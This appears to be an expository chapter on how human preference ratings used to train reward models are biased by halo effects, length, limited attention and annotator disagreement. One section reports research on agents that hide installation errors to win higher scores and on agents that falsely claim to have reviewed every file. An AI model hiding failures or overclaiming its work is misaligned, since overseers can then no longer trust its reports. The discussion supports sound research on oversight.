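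The researchers then used regression to find the weights that best predict the overall ratings from the error marks. Each weight is the expected drop in the rating when that error is present. They used the Lasso, a type of regression that sets a weight to zero if it adds too little to the prediction.

Six of the ten types received some weight. Refusal had the most, while factual errors and inconsistency had much less. The four types with no weight, including harmful answers, were also the rarest. Annotators may still care about harm, but the data contain too few harmful answers to tell how much.

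The low weight on factuality could mean that annotators cared little about factual errors, or that they missed them. A refusal is obvious at a glance, but a factual error may take a search to find. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, annotators reached 0.94 when marking refusals and 0.64 when marking factual errors. Different people also gave the overall ratings and marked the errors. If the raters overlooked an error that the other group marked, the regression would treat it as unimportant. A reward model trained on the ratings would learn the low weight in either case.

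Hu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *DecipherPref*, found a similar pattern in 5,000 of the Reddit summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. They used GPT-4 to label each summary's features, such as whether it was clear and how many made-up facts it contained. For each comparison, they counted every feature of the preferred summary as beating every feature of the other, excluding features the two summaries shared.

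Among the features of summaries, serving the same purpose as the original post ranked first, with a strength of 0.074, and clarity ranked second. Having no invented facts ranked seventh, at 0.038, and having many ranked last, at 0.007. In this version of the Bradley–Terry model, a feature's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Serving the right purpose beats having no invented facts about 66% of the time, and having no invented facts beats having many about 85% of the time. Summaries with a single invented fact were neither among the favourites nor among the least liked. Annotators evidently marked summaries down for being full of inventions, but only a little for having one.

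The weights also depend on what annotators have just been doing. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, overall ratings followed the errors more closely when they came from people who had also marked errors than when they came from people who had never seen the list. Asking about particular errors first will therefore produce different overall scores than only asking how good an answer is, even if the annotators are similar.

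### The halo effect

People also made the error marks that this section has so far treated as the truth about each answer. Hosking and colleagues tested these marks by showing some outputs under the wrong prompt. Instructions for making sloe gin, for example, are irrelevant to someone who wanted a news article summarised, but they are no less true. Annotators rated these mismatched outputs below the other output in the pair more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked the outputs as less relevant and as inconsistent with the request, and they didn't mark them down for repetition, refusal or formatting. But they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither error depends on the prompt.

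This looks like the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of separate qualities. Psychologists have studied it since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly form an opinion of an answer and, if that opinion is bad, expect to find errors. Some annotators may instead have taken "factually incorrect" to mean "wrong for this request". But their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request, and this misreading wouldn't easily explain the extra marks for self-contradiction.

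A second experiment tested whether style has the same effect. The researchers used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Other outputs had no style instruction or used very simple or very complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in all 1,500 outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of them to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found factual errors, excluding refusals.

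| Style of the answer | Factual errors according to annotators | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Annotators reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious answers, but only about a tenth as many in the assertive ones. They thought the cautious answers were the least accurate, but by the researchers' count those answers were the most accurate, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Annotators also found inconsistency in only 2.6% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 19.3%.

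The researchers concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased, since they knew what they were looking for. The 300 outputs also covered five styles. If they were evenly spread, each style had about 60, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The difference between 2.2% and 24.6% is much too large to dismiss as a matter of a few answers.

A halo effect can change a judge's choice without changing their priorities. Suppose the accuracy-minded judge can't check the facts, and so perceives accuracy as halfway between an answer's true accuracy and its tone. Answer A now seems to have an accuracy of 0.65 and answer B 0.7. The judge still gives accuracy half the weight, and would sincerely say it matters most, but now prefers A, by 0.775 to 0.66. Tone counts twice, once for itself and once as evidence of accuracy, so its effective weight rises from 0.1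 to 0.35, while the weight on true accuracy falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the outputs in the second experiment, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between complex language and overall quality was 0.53. Hosking and colleagues note that the causal direction is unclear. Assertive answers may seem better, or good answers may seem more assertive, and a halo effect could produce either result.

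### What people say they want and what they reward

If halos are common, people's stated priorities should be a poor guide to which features get high ratings. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested this on PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Its 1,396 participants first rated how important various qualities of an AI's answers were to them, from 0 to 100. They then chatted with several models and rated 29,347 answers from 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt.

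Participants rated helpfulness (89.6 on average) and factuality (88.7) as most important. Nobody had asked them about length, but it had the strongest link to their ratings. An answer that was longer by one standard deviation, a typical difference between answers to the same prompt, scored 5.6 points higher. Closeness to the prompt added 3.7 points, lists and headings added 1.9 per standard deviation, and language typical of refusals or AI disclaimers lowered scores by 2.1. These effects are adjusted for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen.

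The measured factors, including which model wrote the answer, together explained only about a quarter of the variation in ratings, so most of what people responded to remains unidentified. Some of the measures were also crude. The measure of "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalised words, which a made-up answer can contain just as easily.

Participants who said they valued a quality more did not give noticeably more weight to the text measure of that quality. A link did appear when Chen and colleagues instead measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model behind the answer. People who cared more about factuality gave higher ratings to models that others found factual, and the same was true on average across the seven qualities. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality.

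People therefore seem to reward the qualities they say they value, as far as they can perceive them. However, participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists as more helpful, though length and lists do not necessarily give an answer these qualities. In terms of the weighted sum, many participants may have given the factors sensible weights but let length and layout influence how they scored each factor. The data cannot prove this, because participants described only the answer they had chosen, and did so after the conversation had ended.

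Asking people why they chose an answer doesn't reveal the influence of length either. The reasons participants gave closely matched how well they thought the answer did on the quality they named, but were almost unrelated to the answer's measured features. Psychologists have long known that the weights people say they give to different factors only partly match the weights implied by their judgements, and that people will even explain choices they did not make.

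Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight, but the difference was modest. The average effect of length was 5.6 points, and a typical difference in how often people made such requests was associated with an effect 0.8 points smaller. Many people who asked for brevity probably still rated longer answers higher.

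### Differences between datasets

The weights a developer can recover from ratings also depend on who gave the ratings and what the prompts were. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compared three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public type in their own prompts and vote between two anonymous answers. In MultiPref, two experts and two non-experts judge each pair. PRISM focuses on values and controversial topics. For each of 40 traits, the researchers had a language model decide which answer in each pair showed more of the trait, then checked whether people had chosen that answer.

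The table below converts their agreement figures into the approximate share of cases where people chose the answer with more of the trait. It leaves out pairs that the language model rated equal on that trait.

| Trait | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| More structured formatting | 62% | 75% | 73% |
| More factually correct | 68% | 76% | 76% |
| More polite | 51% | 71% | 63% |
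| Refuses to answer | 13% | 59% | 34% |
| More offensive | 87% | 15% | 29% |

Chatbot Arena voters hardly cared about politeness and strongly disliked refusals, while MultiPref annotators slightly preferred refusals. The prompts may explain part of this difference, since some of MultiPref's come from a dataset that Anthropic built to train assistants to be helpful and harmless. Refusing is right when a prompt asks how to hurt someone, but not when it asks how to make sloe gin. A reward model trained on one of these collections would score refusals quite differently from one trained on the other. Arena voters also tended to prefer the more offensive answer, but the trait applied to only 70 of 10,000 pairs, some of which may have been requests for crude jokes.

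Correctness matched annotators' choices better than length did in all three collections, which seems to contradict Hosking and colleagues' finding that factual errors counted for little. One reason is that the table shows how people chose when a trait differed, not how often it differed. The language model labelled about 95% of pairs as differing in length, but only 14% to 30% as differing in correctness. Findeis and colleagues multiplied agreement beyond chance by how often a trait applied, and in MultiPref length scored 0.34 and correctness 0.07. A whole dataset used to train a reward model therefore contains many more choices that match length than correctness.

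The labels for correctness are also doubtful. When two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs themselves, the language model agreed with them on which answer was longer 95% of the time, but on which was more correct only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. It also tended to call an answer more correct if it was longer, better structured and more confident. Such answers may have been more correct, or the language model may have shown the same halo effect as people. Hosking and colleagues' hand-checked answers are better evidence about factual errors, though there are far fewer of them.

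The type of annotator mattered less than the collection. In MultiPref, the combined score for favouring longer answers was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts and 0.37 for non-experts. Hu and colleagues found that people rating news summaries preferred long ones that covered more of the article, but the longest summaries of Reddit posts had no such clear advantage.

### Differences between judges

People who judge the same texts on the same form can still weigh them differently. *LLM-RUBRIC* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways reasonable judges can differ. They may have different preferences, such as for concise or detailed answers, they may combine the same preferences differently, or they may express the same opinion with different numbers, so that one judge's 3 out of 4 is another's 4.

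The researchers studied conversations between people and chatbots about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Judges answered eight specific questions about each conversation, on matters such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and then rated the user's overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict a judge's overall rating from that judge's eight answers and a language model's answers to the same form.

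With one set of weights for all judges, the network's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual ratings in 223 real conversations. Correcting for how each judge used the scale raised this to 0.65, and letting the network learn separate weights for each judge raised it to 0.72. Some of the apparent disagreement therefore came from judges using the scale differently, and some from their giving different weight to each quality. Halo effects may inflate all three correlations, because a judge who liked a conversation may have rated it higher on every question. Hashemi and colleagues cite earlier research in which one judge's ratings of coherence and relevance could be as closely related as different judges' ratings of the same quality.

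Chen and colleagues found lasting individual differences in PRISM too, especially over length. On a common scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal. But with about six conversations per person, the researchers could not reliably tell which people these were.

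Two annotators may weight factors differently and both be right, as when an experienced engineer and a beginner need different amounts of detail. But if the developer has said that accuracy comes first, an annotator who puts tone first is making a mistake.

### Whether length and confidence are signs of quality

Length and confidence are often good guides to quality, and a preference for long or confident answers is a fault only when they are not. A longer answer can cover more. Half of the answers in PRISM had no more than 57 words, and at that length an extra sentence is more likely to add information than padding. Hu and colleagues found that short summaries often left out important content. In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive, which is roughly how a sensible reader would rate them. Confidence can also be informative because people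 who know a subject tend to hedge less.

Developers sometimes try to separate style from substance statistically. *MedArena* (2026), which collects doctors' choices between models' answers to medical questions, adds style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(skill of A's model − skill of B's model + weighted differences in style)

Here style means length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. The formula estimates how much each of these affects the vote and removes that effect from the skill ratings, whether or not the style was useful. A citation lets a doctor check a claim, and headers help someone reading between patients, so a model that provides them may deserve the credit that the adjustment removes.

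The same problem arose on LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena. According to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), adjusting for length and formatting changed the ranking of models there but could not show whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality. In the paper's own analysis of votes on a French site, bold text and a varied vocabulary had the most stable links to winning, and many of the effects of formatting, length and language overlapped. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied assistants that remember things about their users, also found length hard to separate from quality. Relative length was among the five strongest predictors in its model of 291 clear preferences.

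Judging whether annotators give a factor too much weight requires some independent knowledge of which answer is better. Hosking and colleagues' experiment provides this for confidence, because the researchers deliberately changed the style of the answers and then checked the facts. Annotators trusted the assertive answers more, although these were no more accurate than the others. They may treat confidence as a good sign because they are used to people, who usually know when they are guessing. But telling a model to sound authoritative gives it no new knowledge.

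Complex language gave the opposite result. The researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of the answers in complex language and 25.0% of those in very simple language, while the annotators' error rates hardly changed. If anything, complexity was a sign of accuracy that annotators failed to use. The numbers are small, but they suggest annotators don't choose cues for their reliability.

The evidence on length is less clear. Experts reward it somewhat less than non-experts do, which suggests that part of its weight is a mistake, but experts may also need less explanation. A direct test requires pairs in which the longer answer is known to be worse. Even if the longer answer is better in 70% of pairs, an annotator who always picks it will be wrong about the other 30%, where a careful reading would have helped most.

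## How limited attention distorts a judgement

Annotators rarely have much time to read carefully. A person who would choose the better of two answers after an hour may choose the worse one after a minute, or pick almost at random. Xing proposes a formula for how hurried choices depart from the oracle score.

### A formula for hurried choices

The formula concerns the log-odds of a choice, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of choosing the first of two answers. Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds equal the gap between the two scores, so log-odds of 1 mean a probability of about 73%. Xing replaces that gap with

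log-odds = η + βΔ\*

Here Δ\* is the true difference in quality, meaning the first answer's oracle score minus the second's. The multiplier β ≥ 0 measures how much of that difference the annotator detects. The default η is a bias towards one answer that would exist even if the two were equally good, such as a habit of choosing whichever comes first or a liking for bullet points.

Suppose a tenant pastes a lease into a chatbot and asks how to get out of it. The lease requires three months' notice, but a break clause would let the tenant leave sooner. Answer A explains both, after four paragraphs of background. Answer B gives the notice period in its first line and misses the break clause. If their oracle scores are 2 and 1, Δ\* is 1. Annotators who check both answers against the lease might have a β of 1, and 73% of them would choose A. If they skim, β may drop to 0.2, and only 55% would choose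 A. If they also lean towards short answers, with η at −0.5, the log-odds of choosing A fall to −0.3, and 57% would choose B. This default doesn't weaken when attention drops, so it affects the choice more when annotators detect less of the difference in quality.

The idea behind β comes from the economics of rational inattention, which assumes that people gather information only while it seems worth the effort. Xing shows that, for such a person, β is the inverse of the cost of information. An annotator who earns a fixed sum per pair can therefore have a low β without being careless. Xing uses the formula as a working description of annotators in general but does not derive it from first principles for all of them.

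Low attention does little harm to a ranking if it is equally low for every pair and there is no default. If β is 0.2 for every pair, each gap between the fitted scores is a fifth of its true size, but the order stays the same. The ranking becomes unreliable when annotators detect much more of the difference in some pairs than in others.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Annotators may split evenly on two messages of condolence because the messages are equally kind. They may also split evenly on the two age calculators described earlier, one of which fails for people born on 29 February, because nobody tried that date. Δ\* is near zero for the condolence messages, while for the calculators Δ\* is large and β is near zero. Xing calls the first kind of pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden".

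Bradley–Terry gives both pairs a score gap of about zero. That is right for the condolences, but in the other pair it trains the reward model to ignore the bug. Many of the flaws that developers most want to catch are hidden, such as a false premise in a fluent answer or harm that a plan causes only later. Xing advises being especially suspicious of near-even splits on safety-related pairs.

Limited attention also undermines the common rule of buying comparisons that split annotators evenly. The rule follows from the standard model, in which a judgement is most informative when its outcome is most uncertain. But if β is zero and there is no default, each judgement is a coin flip, so its outcome is as uncertain as possible, yet it carries no information about which answer is better.

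### Right majorities, wrong ranking

Uneven attention can also produce a false ranking even when most annotators choose correctly in every pair. Suppose the lease example also had an answer C, which says fluently that one month's notice is enough and has an oracle score of 0. Annotators who see B next to C notice at once that the two disagree, and check the lease. Those who see A next to C may never reach the paragraph where A contradicts C.

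Xing works through a case with these scores of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators prefer A to B and A to C, each with log-odds of ε, a small positive number. They prefer B to C with log-odds of 5ε. The majority favours the better answer in every pair, and there is no default. In the formula, β is ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C.

No set of scores can reproduce these choices exactly. If A beats B by ε and B beats C by 5ε, then A should beat C by 6ε, but annotators prefer it by only ε. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores therefore means finding a compromise. Only differences count, so C's score can stay at 0 while a and b stand for the scores of A and B. When ε is small and annotators judge each pair equally often, the best fit is the one that minimises the squared errors:

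(ε − (a − b))² + (ε − a)² + (5ε − b)²

Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives 2a − b = 2ε and 2b − a = 4ε. Doubling the first equation and adding the second gives 3a = 8ε, so a = 8ε/3 and b = 2a − 2ε = 10ε/3. The fit ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and most annotators preferred it to B.

B scores higher than A because annotators could easily see B's advantage over C but had trouble seeing A's. The reversal doesn't require a tiny ε. At ε = 0.4, annotators choose A over each rival 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The exact fit gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11, so it predicts that 53% of annotators will prefer B to A.

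B overtakes A only when attention is very uneven. If each pair is judged equally often, B's margin over C must exceed A's margin over C by more than twice A's margin over B. In this example, annotators detect ten times as much of the difference between B and C as of the difference between A and C. The result also depends on which pairs the developer pays annotators to compare. If they judged A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fit would put A first again, even though their preferences were unchanged.

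### Why labels alone cannot separate the causes

Choices alone don't contain enough information for a developer to avoid such errors by estimating attention and defaults along with quality. Suppose 60% of annotators choose the first of two answers, which corresponds to log-odds of about 0.4. Each row of this table explains the result equally well.

| Explanation | True difference Δ\* | Attention β | Default η | η + βΔ\* |
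|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first answer is slightly better, and annotators see it | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The first answer is much better, but the difference is hidden | 4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| The first answer is worse, but has the more appealing format | −1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Another hundred thousand judgements would estimate the 60% figure more precisely, but would not help decide between the rows. Xing proves that, in general, any set of true scores can account for any set of choice probabilities, given suitable defaults. A larger reward model or a better estimation method would not solve the problem, because the choices depend only on the sum η + βΔ\*.

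If there are no defaults, most annotators choose the better answer in each pair, and only how much better it is remains unknown. The size of that gap matters because it affects a model's average score. Some defaults can't be detected from the choices. For example, if annotators give every answer with headings the same bonus of 0.5, Bradley–Terry scores can fit the choices perfectly even though they include the bonus as if it were quality.

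Developers need more than the annotators' choices to tell the explanations apart. Showing each pair in random order cancels out, on average, a bias towards the left-hand answer, but it doesn't remove a preference for headings, because headings move with their answer.

### How many judgements a hidden difference needs

Even with no default and a known β, poor attention makes judgements expensive. Suppose one answer is better by δ and the developer only wants to know which. Xing shows that any method with an error rate of at most α needs at least this many independent judgements:

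n ≥ 2(1 − 2α)² / (βδ · tanh(βδ/2))

At an error rate of 5%, the numerator is 1.62. If βδ is 1, so that 73% of annotators choose the better answer, the bound is 1.62/0.462, or 4 judgements after rounding up. If βδ is 0.1, only 52.5% choose it, and the bound is 325. At such low levels, halving attention roughly quadruples the bound, because tanh is close to its argument when the argument is small.

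These are minimums, and practical methods need more. A simple majority vote needs 11 people in the easier case. MultiPref has four judgements per pair, which is high for a collection of human choices. A reward model pools what it learns from similar pairs, so it may pick up a fault that recurs in thousands of texts even if few people notice it in each one. But this requires people to notice the fault more often than chance and to have no default that favours the faulty text. If such a default outweighs what they detect, collecting more judgements makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

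### Do real votes fail to add up?

In the lease example, A's margin over C was inconsistent with the other two margins. Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in Chatbot Arena, where scores belong to whole models rather than single answers. Xing dropped ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The test splits the log-odds into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder that none can. The cyclic share is 31% in the lease example.

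The leftover in the Arena votes was 4.2%. Chance alone produces some leftover, so Xing simulated votes from models that did have consistent scores. The leftover in these simulations averaged 2.5%, and fewer than one in a hundred reached 4.2% (p = 0.008). No assignment of one score per model fits the Arena votes, but the misfit is small, and the evidence for it is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

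Circular preferences can arise without inattention, as Xing acknowledges, because the votes combine many people and prompts. For example, three equal groups of perfectly careful voters might compare three models. If one group ranks them X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and the last ranks them Z, X, Y, then together they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two to one. Similar circles can occur when models are good at different kinds of prompts.

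*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a larger analysis, supports another explanation. It examined 1.8 million Arena votes and found that the stronger of two closely related models wins more often than Bradley–Terry predicts. Based on the two models' results against the same opponents, Llama 3 70B should beat Llama 3 8B in 60.3% of decisive votes, but it won 64.7% of 7,797. For two versions of the same model, the log-odds of a win were 1.37 times what the scores implied. The likely reason is that such models share most of their strengths and quirks, so the vote depends on the few details that differ, whereas a vote between unlike models is partly a matter of taste.

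Bakshi and colleagues count this against the attention account. In its simplest form, that account predicts that votes between models that are hard to tell apart will split more evenly than the models' scores imply. Voters did call more ties between versions of one model (44%, against 35% for unrelated models), so part of the difficulty may show up as ties. Xing's formula can also fit the finding, since differences may be easier to spot between otherwise similar answers, which would mean a higher β. But a formula that allows a separate β for every pair can fit nearly any result, which is a weakness. The Arena data refute the assumption of one score per model more clearly than they support any explanation of why it fails.

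### What annotators read

Watching people read is a more direct way to study attention. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the prompt and both answers, and annotators moved the mouse over the text to uncover it. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. A pair and its prompt averaged 356 words in total.

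Annotators rarely skipped the beginning of an answer but skipped increasingly towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. Many apparently decided partway through. Their eyes rested on about 55% of the words in the answers, partly because readers normally skip words like "the". After leaving an answer, they returned to it in 38% of cases if it was the one they eventually chose and in 25% if it was the one they rejected. The researchers interpret this as people confirming that their choice is good rather than checking that the other answer is bad.

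Stopping early is sensible if an answer is hopeless from the first line, but not if the valuable part comes late, as in answer A in the lease example, or if the answer starts well and ends with a dangerous mistake. Agreement between annotators is a poor test of whether skimming harms quality, because annotators who all skip the last paragraph will all miss an error in it and may agree perfectly. de Langis and colleagues relied on this test when they concluded that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality, having found that people who agreed with each other had read about as large a share of the words as people who disagreed (58% against 57%).

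Annotators who reread agreed with each other more often, while those who switched back and forth between the two answers agreed less. Switching may be a sign that a pair is hard to judge, so the data don't show that making people reread would improve their choices. The order of the answers, a common source of default choices, made no detectable difference. The mouse method is slower and less natural than ordinary reading, and some participants complained about this. It may have discouraged participants from finishing, or made them concentrate more.

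An annotator can also notice a flaw without holding it against the answer. One person asked for interesting flavourings for beef patties, and one answer said that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. An annotator lingered on those words but still chose that answer.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) used less artificial equipment to record the eye and mouse movements of 59 online workers who asked chatbots about topics they had picked. These workers, too, focused most on the early part of an answer, though their reading styles varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, others turned back partway, and some barely read at all.

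Models given only the text predicted which answer these users would prefer with about 55% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. A model that used the reading signals reached 64%, but that figure is probably somewhat high because the researchers picked the 50 most useful signals using the same data they tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61%. The further someone had read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it. This may mean that people choose what they have read, or that they keep reading what they like.

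Time spent on an answer is harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues found that users tended to spend longer on answers they liked, but *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) reports a laboratory eye-tracking study in which readers spent slightly longer on the answers they rejected, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A reader may linger out of interest or suspicion, so time spent can't measure β unless we know something about what the reader was looking for.

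### Response times

Response time is much easier to record than gaze. Xing tested the value of response times on data from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known exactly. The participant most sensitive to this difference had a β six times that of the least sensitive.

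A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about which bar was closer to the target, but practically none about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is little for one choice but adds up over many. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

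Two papers from 2025 build on the same link between speed and strength of preference. *Preference Learning with Response Time* argues that adding response times to choices lets a system learn preferences from less data. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, ranks each person's quick choices as stronger preferences than their slow ones. In simulations, this method matched ordinary reward learning with 61% to 83% of the data.

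The advantage disappeared with the recorded response times in MultiPref, where people had judged real text. One possible reason is that MultiPref's annotators also had to say how strong their preference was and explain it, which added time unrelated to the difficulty of the choice. Some people are also faster than others, and longer texts take longer to read.

Response times also can't show that an annotator overlooked a hidden difference that would have made the decision harder. When people compare two tilted bars, everything relevant is in plain view, so a slow choice usually means a close one. But an annotator who never suspects the bug in the age calculator may choose the program with better comments in ten seconds, and that quick choice would count as a strong preference.

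### When part of the work is out of sight

Unlike in the examples so far, the evidence an annotator needs is often not on the screen. When a chatbot searches the web, the user who rates its answer usually hasn't seen the pages it drew on. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands or using other software. When it reports that it has fixed a program, the annotator may see the report but not the commands, and then even a careful reading won't reveal what the report leaves out.

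Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that annotators use what they can see to form a belief about what the model did, then score the behaviour they believe took place. In their main example, an agent has to install software and can use a command that suppresses error messages. The annotator sees only a log. If the log doesn't mention the software, the agent may have skipped the installation, or tried, failed and hidden the failure.

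Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, skipping the job 0, a failure with a visible error −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user won't know to fix it. The trusting annotator thinks there is a 10% chance that a failure lies behind a blank log, so they score a blank log at 0.1 × (−5), or −0.5.

| What the agent does | True average score | Average score from the annotator |
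|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.5 |

Training on these scores would teach the agent to hide its errors unless the annotator thought that more than 80% of blank logs concealed a failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the agent earns a higher score by making people overestimate its work.

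Suspicious annotators cause the opposite problem. In a second example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. Annotators who assume that an empty log means the agent did nothing will give a higher score to an agent that prints pages of detail, even though they would rather not read them. The researchers call this overjustification, and compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

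*When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that if what annotators see depends in a fixed way on what happened, and the behaviour that scores best with them is not truly the best, then that behaviour must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof holds whatever annotators believe about what they can't see, but it assumes that they choose according to those beliefs and make only the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model allows. Real annotators also skim and fall back on defaults, so they will probably do worse.

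Developers could try to correct for what annotators can't see by working out what the annotators believed. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, people approved of videos in which the hand seemed to be holding a ball but was only in front of it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating such approval as evidence that people value a real grasp, since that is what they thought they saw. This would make a mistaken judgement useful, but it requires an accurate model of people's beliefs, and the proposal is still theoretical.

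Knowing people's beliefs may not be enough either. In the installation example, a success looks the same in the log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so feedback cannot reveal whether people value a success with suppressed errors differently from one without. In four small simulated cases, Lang and colleagues tested a version of RLHF that accounted for the annotator's beliefs. This version found the best behaviour in three cases, one of them by luck, while ordinary RLHF found it in none.

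People sometimes see that a result is bad but not why. In *The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a coding agent built 3D scenes of a house with trees and cars, and a person who saw only the finished images commented on the faults. When told that objects were missing, the agent produced scenes in which they overlapped, and when told about the overlap, it lost the objects again. All 30 attempts failed. After the researchers added one instruction about the code, all three new trials succeeded. The study is only an illustration, since it had one evaluator and one task, and the added instruction also gave away the solution.

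Evidence from current agents suggests that what reports leave out matters. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review collections of files small enough for each model to read in full. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent didn't open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80% of those runs, the final report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files.

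The experiment doesn't show where this habit comes from, and no human annotators took part. But the researchers needed a full record of each agent's actions to tell complete reviews from incomplete ones. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects the researchers had planted in the files at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. An annotator who saw only the report would have had little reason to mark those agents down.

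## What pooling annotators can and cannot correct

When one annotator is unreliable, asking several and combining their answers can help, but how much it helps depends on why they disagree.

Suppose a user left cooked rice on the counter overnight and asks a chatbot whether they can reheat it. Answer A tells them to throw it away, because bacteria may have produced a toxin that heat does not destroy. Answer B says the rice is fine if it is steaming hot all the way through. A is the better answer, but annotators could choose B for different reasons. One might lose concentration and click the wrong answer. Another might never have heard of the toxin. A third might know about it but consider the risk small and dislike wasting food.

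Random errors like the misplaced click have no common direction, so they largely cancel out when enough people judge the same pair. Ignorance of the toxin is a lack of competence, and pooling corrects it only if enough of the other annotators know about the toxin. The annotator who dislikes waste has different standards. Asking more people would show how common that view is, but not whether it should count.

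Random error may be a large part of the disagreement in preference data. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies, with two students per pair. Each student compared the two replies and, at a different time, rated them separately. When comparing replies, the two students gave the same verdict (one reply, the other, or "no preference") 59% of the time. A student's comparison matched the preference implied by their own ratings 60% of the time, so students agreed with themselves hardly more often than with each other. The change of format explains some of this, since a student who rates both replies 4 may still prefer one when comparing them directly. But few pairs were contentious in themselves, since only about a quarter of the pairs that sharply divided students in one format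 did so in the other.

### Majority votes and shared bias

The classic argument for pooling is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more than half the time and they make their mistakes independently, the majority becomes more accurate as voters join, and approaches certainty. Take five annotators who are each right 67% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

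10 × 0.67³ × 0.33² + 5 × 0.67⁴ × 0.33 + 0.67⁵ ≈ 0.33 + 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.80

The 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose which three or four annotators are right. But if most people believe that thorough reheating makes any food safe, this shared bias might leave each annotator with only a 30% chance of being right about the rice. By the same formula, the developer is then less likely to get the right answer from a majority vote than from a single annotator.

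| Each annotator is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 67% of the time | 80% | 96% |
| 30% of the time | 16% | 2% |

Inter-annotator agreement does not show which pairs mislead annotators, and it can be slightly higher on those pairs. Two annotators agree on about 56% of pairs if each is right 67% of the time, and on 58% if each is right 30% of the time.

A good average can also hide the problem. If annotators are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of pairs and 30% of the time on the rest, their overall accuracy is 70%. A majority vote of five raises it to 79%, but a majority vote of 25 reaches only 80%, because the larger group gets almost all the ordinary pairs right and almost all the misleading ones wrong.

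### How many independent votes a panel contains

Errors can overlap without being as lopsided as this. Some items are harder for everyone, and people who learned from the same sources tend to get the same things wrong. Statisticians summarise the overlap with a formula for the effective number of votes:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

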